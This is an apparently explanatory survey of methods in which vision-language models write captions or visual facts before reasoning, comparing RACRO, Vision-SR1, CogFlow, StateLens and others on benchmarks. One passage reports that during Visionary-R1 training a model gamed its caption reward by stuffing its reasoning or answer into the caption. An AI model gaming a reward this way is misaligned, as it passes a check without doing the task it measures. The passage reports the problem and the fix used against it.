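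All 15 VLMs in the study did better when they were told what to look for. With GPT-3.5 as the reasoner, their scores on MMStar, whose questions require the image, rose by 0.6 to 6.1 points. When GPT-4o described the images, GPT-3.5 answered 54.5% of the questions correctly if GPT-4o had been told what to look for, and 48.4% if it had been given generic instructions.

The system's results also give a rough idea of how much a description loses. GPT-4o scored 61% when it described the image and then answered from its own description, and 61.6% when it answered directly from the image, so the description was almost as useful as the image for this model and benchmark. Qiao and colleagues also found that most small VLMs did better when GPT-3.5 reasoned for them, while some of the strongest VLMs did worse. GPT-3.5 reasoned better than the language model inside a small VLM, but not better than the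 one inside GPT-4o.

### Rewarding captions that lead to the right answer

In Prism, the VLM gets no feedback on whether its description was useful. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2025) added that feedback through reinforcement learning in their method RACRO, presented in *Perceptual Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning via Reward-Optimized Captioning*. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs, each gets a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded outputs more likely.

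For each image and question, the VLM writes four captions $e_1, \ldots, e_4$. A text-only reasoner tries to answer the question from each one, and a caption's reward depends only on whether the answer is correct:

$$R_i = \mathbb{1}[L(q, e_i) = a^*].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ gives 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Nobody has to write a model caption or judge the caption itself. The training algorithm is a variant of GRPO, a method first developed for mathematical reasoning in text, which compares each reward with the others in its group:

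$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Training raises the probability of captions with a positive $A_i$ and lowers it for those with a negative one. Suppose the VLM writes four captions for the chart with bars at 37 and 52, and the question is again what they add up to:

| Caption | Reasoner's answer | $R_i$ | $A_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is 37 and B is 52 | 89 | 1 | +1 |
| B is taller than A | none | 0 | −1 |
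| A is 37 and B is 57 | 94 | 0 | −1 |
| A is 39 and B is 50 | 89 | 1 | +1 |

The vague caption and the one with a single misreading rightly get lower rewards than the first. The last caption gets both bars wrong but receives the same reward as the first, because its errors cancel out. If all four captions lead to correct answers, or all four to wrong ones, every $A_i$ is zero and the VLM learns nothing from the question.

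The team trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL this way on about 39,000 questions, with a 7B model derived from DeepSeek-R1 as the reasoner. Average accuracy over seven mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 34.6% to 41.6% for the 3B model, from 42.0% to 46.9% for the 7B model and from 52.2% to 54.2% for the 32B model. Replacing the 7B reasoner with a 32B one, with no further training, raised these averages to 47.5%, 48.7% and 56.0%.

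These gains come from several sources. When the finished system is in use, the VLM writes a draft solution as well as a caption, and the reasoner gets both. Gou and colleagues measured what each part contributes:

| Who answers, and from what | 3B VLM | 7B VLM |
|---|---|---|
| VLM, from the image | 34.6 | 42.0 |
| Reasoner, from the question alone | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| Reasoner, with an untrained caption | 32.8 | 33.6 |
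| Reasoner, with a draft solution | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| Reasoner, with both | 38.4 | 45.3 |
| Reasoner, with both, after caption training | 41.6 | 46.9 |

Rewarding the captions therefore added 3.2 points for the 3B model and 1.6 for the 7B model, less than half of the total gain for both. Using an untrained caption with no draft solution did worse than letting the VLM answer by itself, by more than 8 points for the 7B model.

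The average also hides large differences between benchmarks. On MathVision, a set of competition problems, the 3B system improved from 21.9% to 36.3%. But the reasoner scored 36.0% from the question alone, so almost none of that improvement needed the captions. On the vision-only version of MathVerse, where the picture contains the problem, the reasoner scored 10.0% from the question alone. Caption training raised the 3B system's score there from 30.3% to 39.3%, which is much better evidence that the captions had improved.

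Later work in 2025 adjusted the reward. *Clarification as Supervision* (2025) objects that a reward of 1 or 0 gives the captioner little to learn from and proposes one with several levels. *CapRL* (2025) has a language model answer several multiple-choice questions from each caption and uses the average accuracy,

$$R(e) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[L(q_j, e) = a_j^*].$$

A lucky guess on one question then counts for less, and a caption has to cover more of the image to score well. For geometry diagrams, *Generalizable Geometric Image Caption Synthesis* (2025) rewards a caption for both the reasoner's success and its similarity to a reference text, so captions early in training can receive some reward even when the reasoner fails.

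### One model, two passes

The same idea works with a single model that writes the description, reasons from it and helps to judge it. In *Visionary-R1*, Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025) first trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to reason by rewarding only correct answers and the use of a reasoning format. The model learned to write short, empty reasoning that was good enough for easy questions, but it improved little on harder ones.

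Their solution was to make the model write three marked sections, a detailed caption, then the reasoning, then the answer. The reward for each output is

$$R = r_a + r_f + 0.1\, r_c.$$

Here $r_a$ is 1 if the answer is correct, $r_f$ is 1 if the output has the right format, and $r_c$ is 1 if the language part of the same model can answer the question from the caption alone. The training data were 272,600 questions with answers but no example reasoning.

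Even with a weight of 0.1, the caption reward can strongly affect training because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. Suppose the model writes eight well-formatted, correct outputs for an easy question, and four of their captions are sufficient. Those four outputs get a reward of 2.1 and the others get 2.0. The mean is 2.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The caption alone therefore determines which outputs are reinforced on the easy questions where the model would otherwise learn to skip the image.

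Xia and colleagues also tested the format and the caption reward separately, training on smaller datasets:

| Training | MathVista | MMStar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 52.4 |
| Answer and format rewards | 59.0 | 54.2 |
| Caption section added | 62.6 | 60.4 |
| Caption reward added | 64.6 | 62.9 |

Requiring the model to write a caption improved results more than rewarding it for a good one. The results also depended on the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. With a weak penalty, the model put its reasoning in the caption section and left the reasoning section empty. With a strong one, training collapsed and the model produced long, meaningless text. Starting with a strong penalty and gradually relaxing it avoided both problems, and the model scored 64.6% on MathVista, compared with about 61% with either fixed penalty.

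Vision-SR1, which came out three months later, gives the description a larger role. In the method that Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, describe, the model first sees the image and writes a description, a derivation and an answer. In a second pass, the same model gets only the question and its own description:

$$(e, d, a) = M(I, q), \qquad \hat{a} = M(q, e).$$

The first pass earns a reward if $a = a^*$ and the second if $\hat{a} = a^*$, each with a small bonus for the right format. Adding the two rewards would make it hard to tell which pass had gone wrong, so the method computes a separate advantage for each pass and gives them equal weight in training. It needs no second model, but the extra pass lengthened a training run from 10.5 hours to 13 in one comparison.

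The fairest comparison for Vision-SR1 is with a model trained on the same 47,000 questions with rewards for answers only. Averaged over seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 41.5% before training, 50.7% with answer rewards and 52.2% with Vision-SR1. The 3B version scored 35.5%, 47.1% and 48.8%, and Xiaomi's MiMo-VL-7B scored 44.4%, 46.0% and 49.5%. Rewarding the description therefore added 1.5 to 3.5 points, and most of the improvement in the two Qwen models came from answer rewards.

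In the same tests by Li and colleagues, Visionary-R1 averaged 33.9%, slightly below the 35.5% of the model it was trained from. Xia and colleagues, though, had found clear improvements on all four benchmarks they used. The two teams used mostly different benchmarks, so Visionary-R1's gains may not carry over to other kinds of question.

### What the reward prevents and what it cannot

The rewards in RACRO, Visionary-R1 and Vision-SR1 have the same core, and for a model that does both jobs they amount to

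$$R = \mathbb{1}[M(I, q) = a^*] + \lambda\, \mathbb{1}[M(q, e) = a^*] + \text{format},$$

with $\lambda$ as the weight on the description. RACRO uses only the middle term, with a separate reasoner. This term discourages descriptions that are empty, generic or missing the fact that the question asks about. It also discourages misreadings that change the answer. A model trained only on the first term can get full marks with any description at all.

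The middle term measures whether a description is sufficient to answer one question, not whether it is true. The caption with bars at 39 and 50 therefore gets full credit. The term also doesn't penalise false details that are irrelevant to the question, such as the wrong colour for a bar when the question is about height.

If the reasoner can guess the answer from the question alone, the description hardly matters. This is a real possibility, since RACRO's reasoner scored 39.2% without any caption on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions. Comparing captions within a group limits the damage, because when every caption earns the reward, the model learns nothing from that question and no harm is done. A reasoner that guesses correctly only some of the time does more harm, because it rewards some captions at random.

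The model can also earn the reward by putting the answer in the description. For example, "The bars add up to 89" is enough for the second pass to answer correctly, though it states neither bar's height. This happened in Visionary-R1 under the weak penalty. Xia and colleagues therefore tell the judging model to check the caption for reasoning or conclusions and to refuse to answer if it finds any. This check should catch the word "therefore" more reliably than a total stated without explanation.

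A weak reasoner causes the opposite problem, since it can fail even when the caption is good. When Gou and colleagues replaced the reasoner used in training with a 1.5B model or a 7B model not specialised in reasoning, their 7B VLM scored 45.2% and 45.1% respectively, compared with 45.3% without any caption training. Vision-SR1 uses the model itself as the judge, so it probably has the same problem with questions that the model can't yet solve from a correct description.

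Finally, the formula doesn't require the model to base its answer on the description. In the first pass the model has the image, so it can write a sufficient description and then answer without using the description. Li and colleagues tried to measure something close to this with the language shortcut rate, the share of questions that a model answers correctly even though another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, can't reach the correct answer from its description. They report that the rate fell from 10.4% to 9.4% for the 3B model and from 10.1% to 9.8% for the 7B model when the description reward was added. For the 7B model, however, the unweighted average of their seven benchmark figures is 8.7% with or without the reward. The name is also a little misleading, because a model that answers correctly after an incomplete description may have read the missing fact from the image rather than guessed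 from the question.

### Rewarding the reading itself

If the true content of an image is known, training can check the description against it directly. *VTPerception-R1* (2025) has the model write a description, then its reasoning, then an answer, and gives the description 1, 0.5 or 0 points depending on how many of the key visual facts it covers. It also rewards reasoning that is consistent with the description, because scoring the description alone doesn't tie the reasoning to it.

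For geometry problems, *MathFlow* (2025) uses a specialised 7B model to extract the information from a diagram before another model solves the problem. In *CogFlow*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that such pipelines often read the diagram well but then reason without using what they read. They train both steps in their own system.

In CogFlow, the model first writes the points, lines and circles of the diagram with coordinates. A circle, for example, is three numbers, two for its centre and one for its radius. The reward for this reading is

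$$S = \alpha \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{(i,j) \in H} C_{ij}\right) + (1 - \alpha)\, \frac{1 + \cos(\phi(\tilde{I}), \phi(I))}{2}.$$

In the first part, $H$ pairs each shape in the reading with a shape in the true diagram, and $C_{ij}$ is the distance between the two. A perfect reading gives $\exp(0) = 1$, and the value falls as the shapes in the reading get farther from their true positions. For the second part, the system draws a new diagram $\tilde{I}$ from the written reading, and an image encoder $\phi$ compares it with the true one. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two parts. Two misreadings can't cancel out under this reward, because each adds to the total distance.

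The system also uses such scores to decide which description the model reasons from. If a description scores below a threshold, the model writes another, up to a fixed number of attempts. It then reasons from the first description that passes, or from the highest-scoring one if none passes.

A separate reward model then scores how faithful the reasoning is to the reading. To train it, Chen and colleagues took correct solutions and made five damaged versions of each by leaving out or mixing up shapes, inventing facts, applying a theorem where its conditions don't hold, contradicting the geometry, or referring to the same element inconsistently. CogFlow thus rewards an accurate reading and reasoning that follows from it, neither of which the sufficiency reward guarantees. However, training requires the true coordinates, which are feasible to get for geometry diagrams but much harder to get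 for photographs.

### Can the reasoner still see the image?

The methods fall into two groups according to what the reasoning step receives:

| Method | Written text | Training signal | Reasoner sees the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal-CoT | Rationale | Human-written rationales and answers | Yes |
| Compositional CoT | JSON scene graph | None | Yes |
| DePlot | Table | True tables | No |
| Prism | Prose | None | No |
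| RACRO | Caption and draft solution | Reasoner's success | No |
| Visionary-R1 | Caption, then reasoning | Answer, format, sufficient caption | Yes, except when judging captions |
| Vision-SR1 | Description, then reasoning | Answer, format, sufficient description | Yes, except in the second pass |
| CogFlow | Shapes with coordinates | True shapes, faithful reasoning, answer | Yes |

When the reasoner doesn't receive the image, the answer is $a = L(q, e)$, and the image can affect it only through the description $e$. The reasoner can't recover details that the description omits, such as the colours missing from DePlot's tables, or correct a misreading. RACRO reduces this problem by also passing on a draft solution from the model that did receive the image. The advantage of these systems is that they are easy to inspect and upgrade. If an answer is wrong, one can read the description to check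 whether it caused the error, and a better language model can replace the reasoner without any new training on images.

When the reasoner keeps the image, the answer is $a = M(I, q, e)$. The model can use the image to fill gaps in the description or correct mistakes in it. This can improve results, as in Multimodal-CoT, which scored 85.31% with image features and 79.37% with captions. But a correct answer is weaker evidence that the description was good, and a wrong answer could come from the description, the image or the question. To find out which one the model relied on, researchers have to change one and keep the others fixed.

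*Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) is an extreme version of the second approach. It trains the model to give similar answers whether given the image or a detailed caption of it. After training, the model receives only the image and the question.

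## Why can writing down the visual facts first help?

A model can answer a chart question wrongly because it misreads a bar or adds incorrectly. It can also answer wrongly even though it reads the bars and adds correctly when asked to do each separately. Wang and colleagues built a test called StateLens to distinguish these cases. For four of the five VLMs they tested, more than half of the wrong answers were to questions where the model could do both steps separately.

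After some training, writing the visual facts before the answer corrects nearly all of these errors. But training the same models to give only the answer also corrects most of them, so writing the facts first adds less than it might seem.

### Reading, solving and answering

StateLens puts each question to the same model in three separate calls. With $z$ for the true visual facts and hats for the model's outputs, these are

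$$\hat{z} = M(I, q), \qquad \hat{a}_{\text{Solve}} = M(q, z), \qquad \hat{a}_{\text{Direct}} = M(I, q).$$

In the Extract call, the model gets the image and the question but has to report only the facts, such as "37, 52" for the chart with bars A and B. In the Solve call, it gets the question and the true facts but no image. The Direct call has the same inputs as Extract and differs only in its instructions, which require the model to answer without reporting any intermediate values. A composition failure is a question on which Extract and Solve both succeed but Direct fails. Wang and colleagues compare this failure to a known weakness of text-only language models, which can answer every part of a question and still fail on the whole.

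To score Extract exactly, the team needed to know the true facts, so they chose the facts first and generated the questions from them. For each chart in ChartQA, they picked two values on which the source table and the chart's annotation agreed, then asked which was larger, what their difference was and what their sum was. This gave 1,077 test questions on 359 charts, and only exact matches counted as correct. The table shows the results in percent. "Extract, then Solve" means the model solved the question from its own readings.

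| Model | Extract | Solve | Direct | Extract, then Solve | Composition failures among Direct errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.1 | 86.8 | 63.5 | 75.1 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 99.5 | 65.6 | 90.6 | 72.4 |
| Molmo2-O-7B | 75.5 | 94.3 | 58.0 | 79.7 | 65.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.3 | 97.6 | 66.6 | 90.7 | 75.6 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 77.2 | 98.1 | 61.6 | 82.1 | 56.5 |

All five models did much worse when they answered directly than when they did either step alone.

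### One model's 370 errors

The counts for Qwen3.5-9B show where the 72.4% comes from:

| Separate calls | Direct right | Direct wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extract right, Solve right | 676 | 268 |
| Extract wrong, Solve right | 31 | 97 |
| Extract right, Solve wrong | 0 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 707 | 370 |

The model misread the chart in 97 of the 370 errors and couldn't do the calculation in 5. The other 268 errors (72.4%) were composition failures. The model could do both steps on 944 questions (87.7% of the total), but it missed 28.4% of those when it answered directly.

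When the team passed the model's own readings to Solve, the model got 976 questions right. These were the 944 it could solve in parts, plus 32 on which it misread a value but still answered correctly.

Average accuracies alone can't show how common composition failures are. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the averages for the three calls are consistent with composition failures on anywhere from 4.4% to 36.5% of all questions, and the true figure was 14.7%.

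Difficult mental arithmetic can't be the whole explanation either. Among the questions each model could solve in parts, Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed on 26.4% of the comparisons and 17.1% of the sums. Molmo2 failed on 24.8% of the comparisons and 45.4% of the sums, as one would expect if arithmetic were the main difficulty.

The failures also occur outside charts. Wang and colleagues built similar questions from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple objects. Models had to compare, subtract or add two counts. When asked directly, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Molmo2 failed on 54.2% and 57.7% of the questions they could solve in parts. Molmo2 often miscounted, so composition failures made up only 17.7% of its errors on CLEVR.

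### Six ways to train the same model

To find out what repairs these failures, the team fine-tuned each model in six ways on the same 9,993 chart questions. They kept the vision encoder frozen and trained only small additions to the language model's weights, a method called LoRA. For any one model, the training runs differed only in the output format they taught and the matching instruction in the prompt. For the sum of bars at 37 and 52, the outputs were roughly as follows:

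| Training target | Output |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 89 |
| Placeholder first | X; 89 |
| Facts after the answer | 89; 37, 52 |
| Facts first, as a list | 37, 52; 89 |
| Facts first, in a sentence | The first value is 37, and the second is 52; 89 |
| Facts and derivation | The first value is 37, and the second is 52; 37 + 52 = 89; 89 |

The placeholder tests whether the gain comes merely from having an extra field before the answer. Putting the facts after the answer gives the model the same practice in reading charts without letting the facts influence the answer. Comparing the list with the sentence tests whether the form matters, and comparing the sentence with the full derivation tests whether it helps to write out the calculation too. The resulting accuracies, in percent, were:

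| Model | Untrained | Answer only | Placeholder | Facts after | List first | Sentence first | Facts and derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.5 | 86.1 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 92.0 | 92.7 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.6 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 88.5 | 95.0 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Molmo2-O-7B | 58.0 | 77.9 | 75.9 | 80.4 | 91.8 | 91.2 | 90.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 66.6 | 86.7 | 86.2 | 87.7 | 93.7 | 93.8 | 93.9 |
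| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 61.6 | 73.1 | 71.1 | 73.8 | 85.7 | 85.8 | 85.4 |

The position of the facts clearly matters, since every model scored at least 6 points higher with the facts listed before the answer than with either the placeholder or the facts listed after the answer. The placeholder never helped, and listing the facts after the answer helped by at most 2.5 points. On these questions, there was no clear difference between writing a list, a sentence and a full derivation.

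But most of the improvement over the untrained models came from training on this type of question. Qwen3.5 gained 22.4 points from answer-only training and another 7.0 from listing the facts first. Answer-only training also repaired most of the composition failures, 58.5–82.5% across the five models, compared with 90.2–99.6% when the models wrote the facts first. Qwen3.5 repaired 221 of its 268 failures with the answer alone and 267 with a list. Listing the facts also led to fewer errors on questions that had been answered correctly before training, 3 compared with 19.

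With enough training, a model may gain little from writing the facts first. On CLEVR, with 158,226 training questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 37.5% to 93.7% with answer-only training and to 95.4% with the facts first. Answer-only training repaired 95.3% of its composition failures, compared with 96.8% when it wrote the facts. The gap is smaller than on the chart questions, but the amount of training may not be the only reason, because the two sets of questions differ in other ways too.

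### When the calculation needs writing too

A derivation helped much more when the question took several steps. Wang and colleagues tested this on questions with three chart values, such as adding two and subtracting the third. Accuracy on these, in percent, was:

| Model | Answer only | List first | Sentence first | Facts and derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.3 | 67.7 | 68.4 | 83.5 |
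| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.9 | 84.5 | 87.3 | 89.0 |
| Molmo2-O-7B | 22.7 | 68.7 | 68.7 | 82.8 |

In one example, the chart gave the share of obese adults as 0.8 in Laos, 9.8 in Brazil and 1.5 in Japan. The task was to add Japan's value to the difference between the other two, for a total of 10.5. Molmo2 listed all three values correctly but answered 11.5.

Errors like this are common when a model writes the facts but not the calculation. Qwen2.5-VL-7B listed all three values correctly on 245 questions and still got 48 of them wrong. On the two-value questions, this happened on only 7 out of 962. When the calculation has a second step, the model has to produce an intermediate result without writing it down, just as it has to produce the bar heights without writing them down when it answers directly.

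The derivation did not help the model read the image more accurately. Over the whole set that included the three-value questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote the correct facts on 86.0% of questions with the sentence alone and 84.0% with the derivation, although it answered more questions correctly with the derivation. Adding the derivation changed accuracy by between −2.8 and +1.9 points on the other tasks in that set, which were looking up a value in a small table, finding the middle of three counts and comparing sets of colours.

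### Reading silently is not enough

A model can benefit from its own readings without training. Splitting the work into two calls raised the untrained Qwen3.5 from 65.6% to 90.6%, but a single prompt asking it to identify the two values first and then use them raised it to only 66.7%.

The contrast arises because that prompt also told the model to return only the final answer, without the values or its reasoning, so Qwen3.5 had to do the reading silently. Telling a model to look first doesn't put any facts in the text for the answer to draw on. The other four models did worse with this prompt than with Direct. InternVL3.5 dropped to 11.6%, mostly because 78.8% of its responses didn't fit the required format.

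Two other results for the untrained Qwen3.5 suggest that it needs to write down the facts but doesn't need a second call. On the three-value arithmetic and the table lookups, it wrote short calculations unprompted in the Direct call and had no composition failures on the 218 questions it could solve in parts. When it had to find the middle of three counts, it failed on 47 of the 62 questions it could solve in parts.

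The other result comes from prompting the model to state the relevant values briefly and then calculate, all in one call with the image present. The model then correctly answered at least 259 of the 268 composition failures, but the same prompt made results worse overall on ordinary ChartQA questions.

### When a model reasons from its own captions

*Caption This, Reason That* (Weng, Webb and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in very different tests, modelled on cognitive science. Each picture was either blank or showed one or more everyday objects, such as a chair or a boat, in the corners of a plain background. In the perception tasks, the model had to identify an object or say which corner it was in. The attention tasks added distracting objects to the same picture, and the memory tasks put blank or irrelevant pictures between the object and the answer. In each case, the model had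 to report a property of one object or compare two objects.

The researchers then replaced each picture with a caption that the same model had written in a separate conversation. They also tried keeping the pictures next to these captions, and replacing the pictures with captions known to be true. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy in percent was:

| Task | Pictures | Own captions | Pictures and own captions | True captions |
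|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, category | 83.7 | 85.0 | 77.5 | 81.7 |
| Perception, location | 44.3 | 73.0 | 54.5 | 99.3 |
| Attention, object picked by category | 55.9 | 77.9 | 54.1 | 78.1 |
| Attention, object picked by location | 57.5 | 75.6 | 55.8 | 66.0 |
| Memory, category | 78.6 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 84.9 |
| Memory, location | 42.2 | 69.1 | 59.3 | 89.6 |

On the location tasks, the model's own captions helped a lot, but true captions helped much more. Weng and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is using visual information rather than seeing it, but their figures suggest that both matter. In the perception task, the model gained 28.7 points from its own captions and another 26.3 from true ones, so it was still misplacing many objects.

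The prompt for the original task already suggested reasoning step by step, so the model was free to write down the locations itself. Separating reading from reasoning also can't explain all of the gain. When the model only had to say which corner an object was in, it was right 33.3% of the time from the picture and 73.3% from its own caption, although answering from the picture and writing the caption both required it to read the same fact. The caption prompt was much shorter and asked explicitly for the object's category and location, which may have made the reading easier.

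Captions also helped GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, on location tasks. Its accuracy at picking out an object by its location rose from 75.9% to 91.3%. On category tasks, however, captions sometimes lowered accuracy. In a set of medium-complexity tasks that combined several abilities, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 89.3% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's from 88.0% to 76.7%. The likely cause is that the models sometimes named the wrong object in their captions, since correct captions did no harm on these tasks.

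In *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on individual skills and tested them on tasks that combined those skills. The models struggled with these tasks, but did notably better when they described the image before reasoning and were rewarded for grounding their text in the image.

### Does the image get in the way?

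For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, captions alone worked better than captions with the pictures on all the perception, attention and memory tasks. *DISSECT* (Kukreja, Sah et al., 2026) reports the same for school chemistry questions. InternVL3-78B scored 62.4% from the image and 64.7% when told to think step by step. It scored 68.9% when it answered in a second call from its own description alone, and 63.6% when that call also included the image.

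Using their own descriptions instead of the image made almost no difference for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Chemistry accuracy rose by exactly 0.8 points in all three models, which is oddly uniform. The paper also gives the total as 18 models but lists only 17. Both are reasons for caution about its figures.

StateLens provides weaker evidence that the image interferes. When the team kept the chart in the input during the Solve call, accuracy fell only from 86.8% to 85.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 94.3% to 92.1% for Molmo2. The fine-tuned models also had access to the image while they wrote the facts and the answer. An image probably does less harm when the accompanying text states exactly the values needed and the prompt tells the model to use them.

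### What might the written words change?

Writing down the visual facts first may help because the model does extra computation for every token it writes. The placeholder results are only weak evidence against this, because the placeholder was just a few tokens long.

Another possibility is that visual information becomes usable too late in the model's layers. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this by asking VLMs questions about pictured things, such as which country a glacier is in. They kept only pictures whose subject the VLM could name, and compared its answers with those of a text-only model given the name in words. Of 14 VLMs, 11 did worse than their text-only counterparts. LLaVA-1.5-13B, from 2023, got 28% right, while the language model it was built on got 44%.

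A text-only model retrieves much of its stored information about a name in its early layers, at the positions of the name's tokens. In three LLaVA-type models, probes couldn't reliably identify the pictured object until the middle-to-late layers, after the layers that would normally look up the facts. If the model writes the object's name, such as "Perito Moreno Glacier", the name enters the first layer as ordinary text, and the early layers can look up facts about it.

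In a causal test, the researchers took questions that only the text-only models had answered correctly and copied early-layer outputs from those models into the LLaVA-type models. This recovered 35% of the lost accuracy on average, compared with 16% when they copied the outputs to random positions. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) describes a similar problem in text-only models, which sometimes answer the first part of a two-part question in layers too late for them to answer the second. Feeding the later hidden state back into an earlier layer often produced the right answer.

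Step-by-step prompting had the expected effect in some of these VLMs. Pixtral-12B rose from 36% to 48%, slightly above the 45% that its text-only counterpart reached with the same kind of prompt. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained even more, from 28% to 43%, and late recognition can't explain that gain because probes could identify the pictured object from the model's earliest layers on.

The same explanation might apply to charts if a model finishes reading the bar heights only after the layers best suited to adding them have already run. This is a guess, because Venhoff and colleagues tested factual recall, not chart arithmetic.

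### Less tidy questions and wrong facts

The chart questions in StateLens follow templates, and each specifies exactly the values needed to answer it. To see whether composition failures also occur on natural questions, Wang and colleagues annotated 443 human-written questions from ChartQA. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had 20 composition failures, or 23.0% of its direct errors, and Molmo2 had 11, or 13.3%. On the template questions, the shares were 40.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 65.5% for Molmo2.

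The two sets of figures are not directly comparable. For the human-written questions, the Direct call let the models reason in writing, which probably prevented some failures. Extract was also harder, since a question about the highest bar, for example, required every candidate value with its correct label and unit. Molmo2 succeeded at Extract on only 120 of the 443 questions, and only those could count as composition failures. Natural questions may therefore cause more such failures than these figures suggest, or written reasoning may already have prevented many of them.

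The facts in StateLens are also designed to cover the question, whereas a general caption often leaves out small objects. In *GEASS*, Li and Zhang (2026) had four VLMs write a general caption and then answer questions using both the caption and the image. Accuracy rose by 5.4 to 7.4 points when the caption mentioned the subject of the question, and fell by 4.8 to 14.5 points when it didn't.

Models trained to write the facts first sometimes answered correctly despite writing wrong facts. This happened in 2.7–6.3% of their correct answers on the two-value chart questions and 6.9–18.2% on the more varied set. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to find the group with the middle of three counts, it chose correctly on 72 of the 86 questions where it wrote at least one count wrong. But on three-value arithmetic, none of its 46 wrong readings led to a correct answer.

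Models also use incorrect facts supplied by someone else. When the team gave untrained models false values in the Solve call but left the chart in view, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the answer that followed from those values on 45.7% of questions, and Molmo2 did so on 38.4%.

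## Which form of intermediate works best: prose, scene graph or picture?

On the chart questions in StateLens, models did about equally well whether they wrote the values as a list or in a sentence. The form could matter more for photographs and puzzles, where a description leaves out more and a picture may show things that are hard to put into words. *Visual Thoughts*, a broad comparison by Cheng and colleagues, found that each of the four forms it tested usually helped and that none was best everywhere. Pictures scored about one point higher than text on average but used several times as many tokens.

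### Four forms on the same questions

The model produced an intermediate, then reasoned from it to an answer. For prose, it wrote a caption that took the question into account. For a scene graph, it wrote JSON, as in the compositional prompting described earlier. For an edited image, it chose operations such as detecting or segmenting objects, and separate vision tools marked up the picture. For a generated image, it wrote a prompt for OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3, then received the new image alongside the original.

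The four models date from 2023 (LLaVA-1.5) and 2024, so the ranking may not hold for current ones. Their average accuracy over nine tasks, in percent, was:

| Model | None | Prose | Scene graph | Edited image | Generated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.4 | 38.6 | 39.5 | 40.1 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.1 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.0 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.5 | 56.5 | 55.6 | 58.3 | 57.7 |
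| GPT-4o | 56.8 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 63.8 | 62.4 |

Comparison with the first column probably makes all four forms look better than they are. The model reasoned step by step in that condition too, but the prompt told it to avoid visual descriptions, which an ordinary chain-of-thought usually contains. Comparing the four forms with each other is fairer, because the second step used the same instruction for each.

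Averaging over the four models instead shows where each form does well:

| Task | None | Prose | Scene graph | Edited image | Generated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP (basic visual features) | 65.5 | 71.1 | 70.2 | 69.2 | 66.3 |
| V\*Bench, position | 49.3 | 56.1 | 59.2 | 56.9 | 54.3 |
| V\*Bench, attributes | 47.4 | 58.3 | 56.2 | 61.0 | 49.6 |
| M³CoT (commonsense) | 69.6 | 73.4 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 76.3 |
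| CoMT (visual operations) | 23.2 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 31.0 | 32.3 |

Prose scored highest on MMVP with all four models, but never beat the scene graph by more than one point. Scene graphs did best on V\*Bench's position questions, which ask how small objects in a large photograph relate to each other, but there are only 76 of them, so GPT-4o's 4-point lead over either kind of picture amounts to three answers. The prose scores for GPT-4o-mini on the two V\*Bench tasks look swapped, since 52.17% is exactly 60 of the 115 attribute questions and 61.84% is 47 of the 76 position questions. Swapping them back would put prose at 58.6 on position, almost level with scene graphs.

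Edited images scored highest on attributes, such as an object's colour, in three of the four models, probably because the editing tools work on the original pixels and can point the model to a small object. A generated image can't do that, because DALL-E 3 receives only the model's written prompt, so any detail of the original must first be put into words. On attribute questions, generated images lowered Qwen2-VL's accuracy from 68.7% to 51.3%. Generated images did better on commonsense questions, where a plausible picture of the situation may be enough.

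Prose used 139 text tokens on average, and scene graphs used 364. Edited images used 92 text tokens and 1,113 image tokens, while generated images used 89 text tokens and 393 image tokens. The picture methods also have to run outside tools. On these figures, prose is the sensible default, since scene graphs used 2.6 times as many tokens and did no better overall.

### Does an intermediate have to be accurate?

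Cheng and colleagues also studied what makes an intermediate useful. Four students rated intermediates from 100 questions on how well they matched the image, how clearly they expressed the visual logic of the question, and how concise they were. Clarity correlated with the models' accuracy at above 0.8, and conciseness also correlated strongly. Fidelity to the image had a correlation below 0.15, which was not statistically significant. The team concludes that an intermediate doesn't need to be a faithful copy of the picture.

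The fidelity scores don't show that false descriptions are harmless, because the scale mixes truth with completeness. A description got the lowest mark if it misrepresented the image, the middle mark if it captured the main content accurately, and the highest if it was also comprehensive. Only truth about the relevant facts should matter for the answer, but a caption that gave only the heights of two bars might get a middling mark even if the question needed nothing more.

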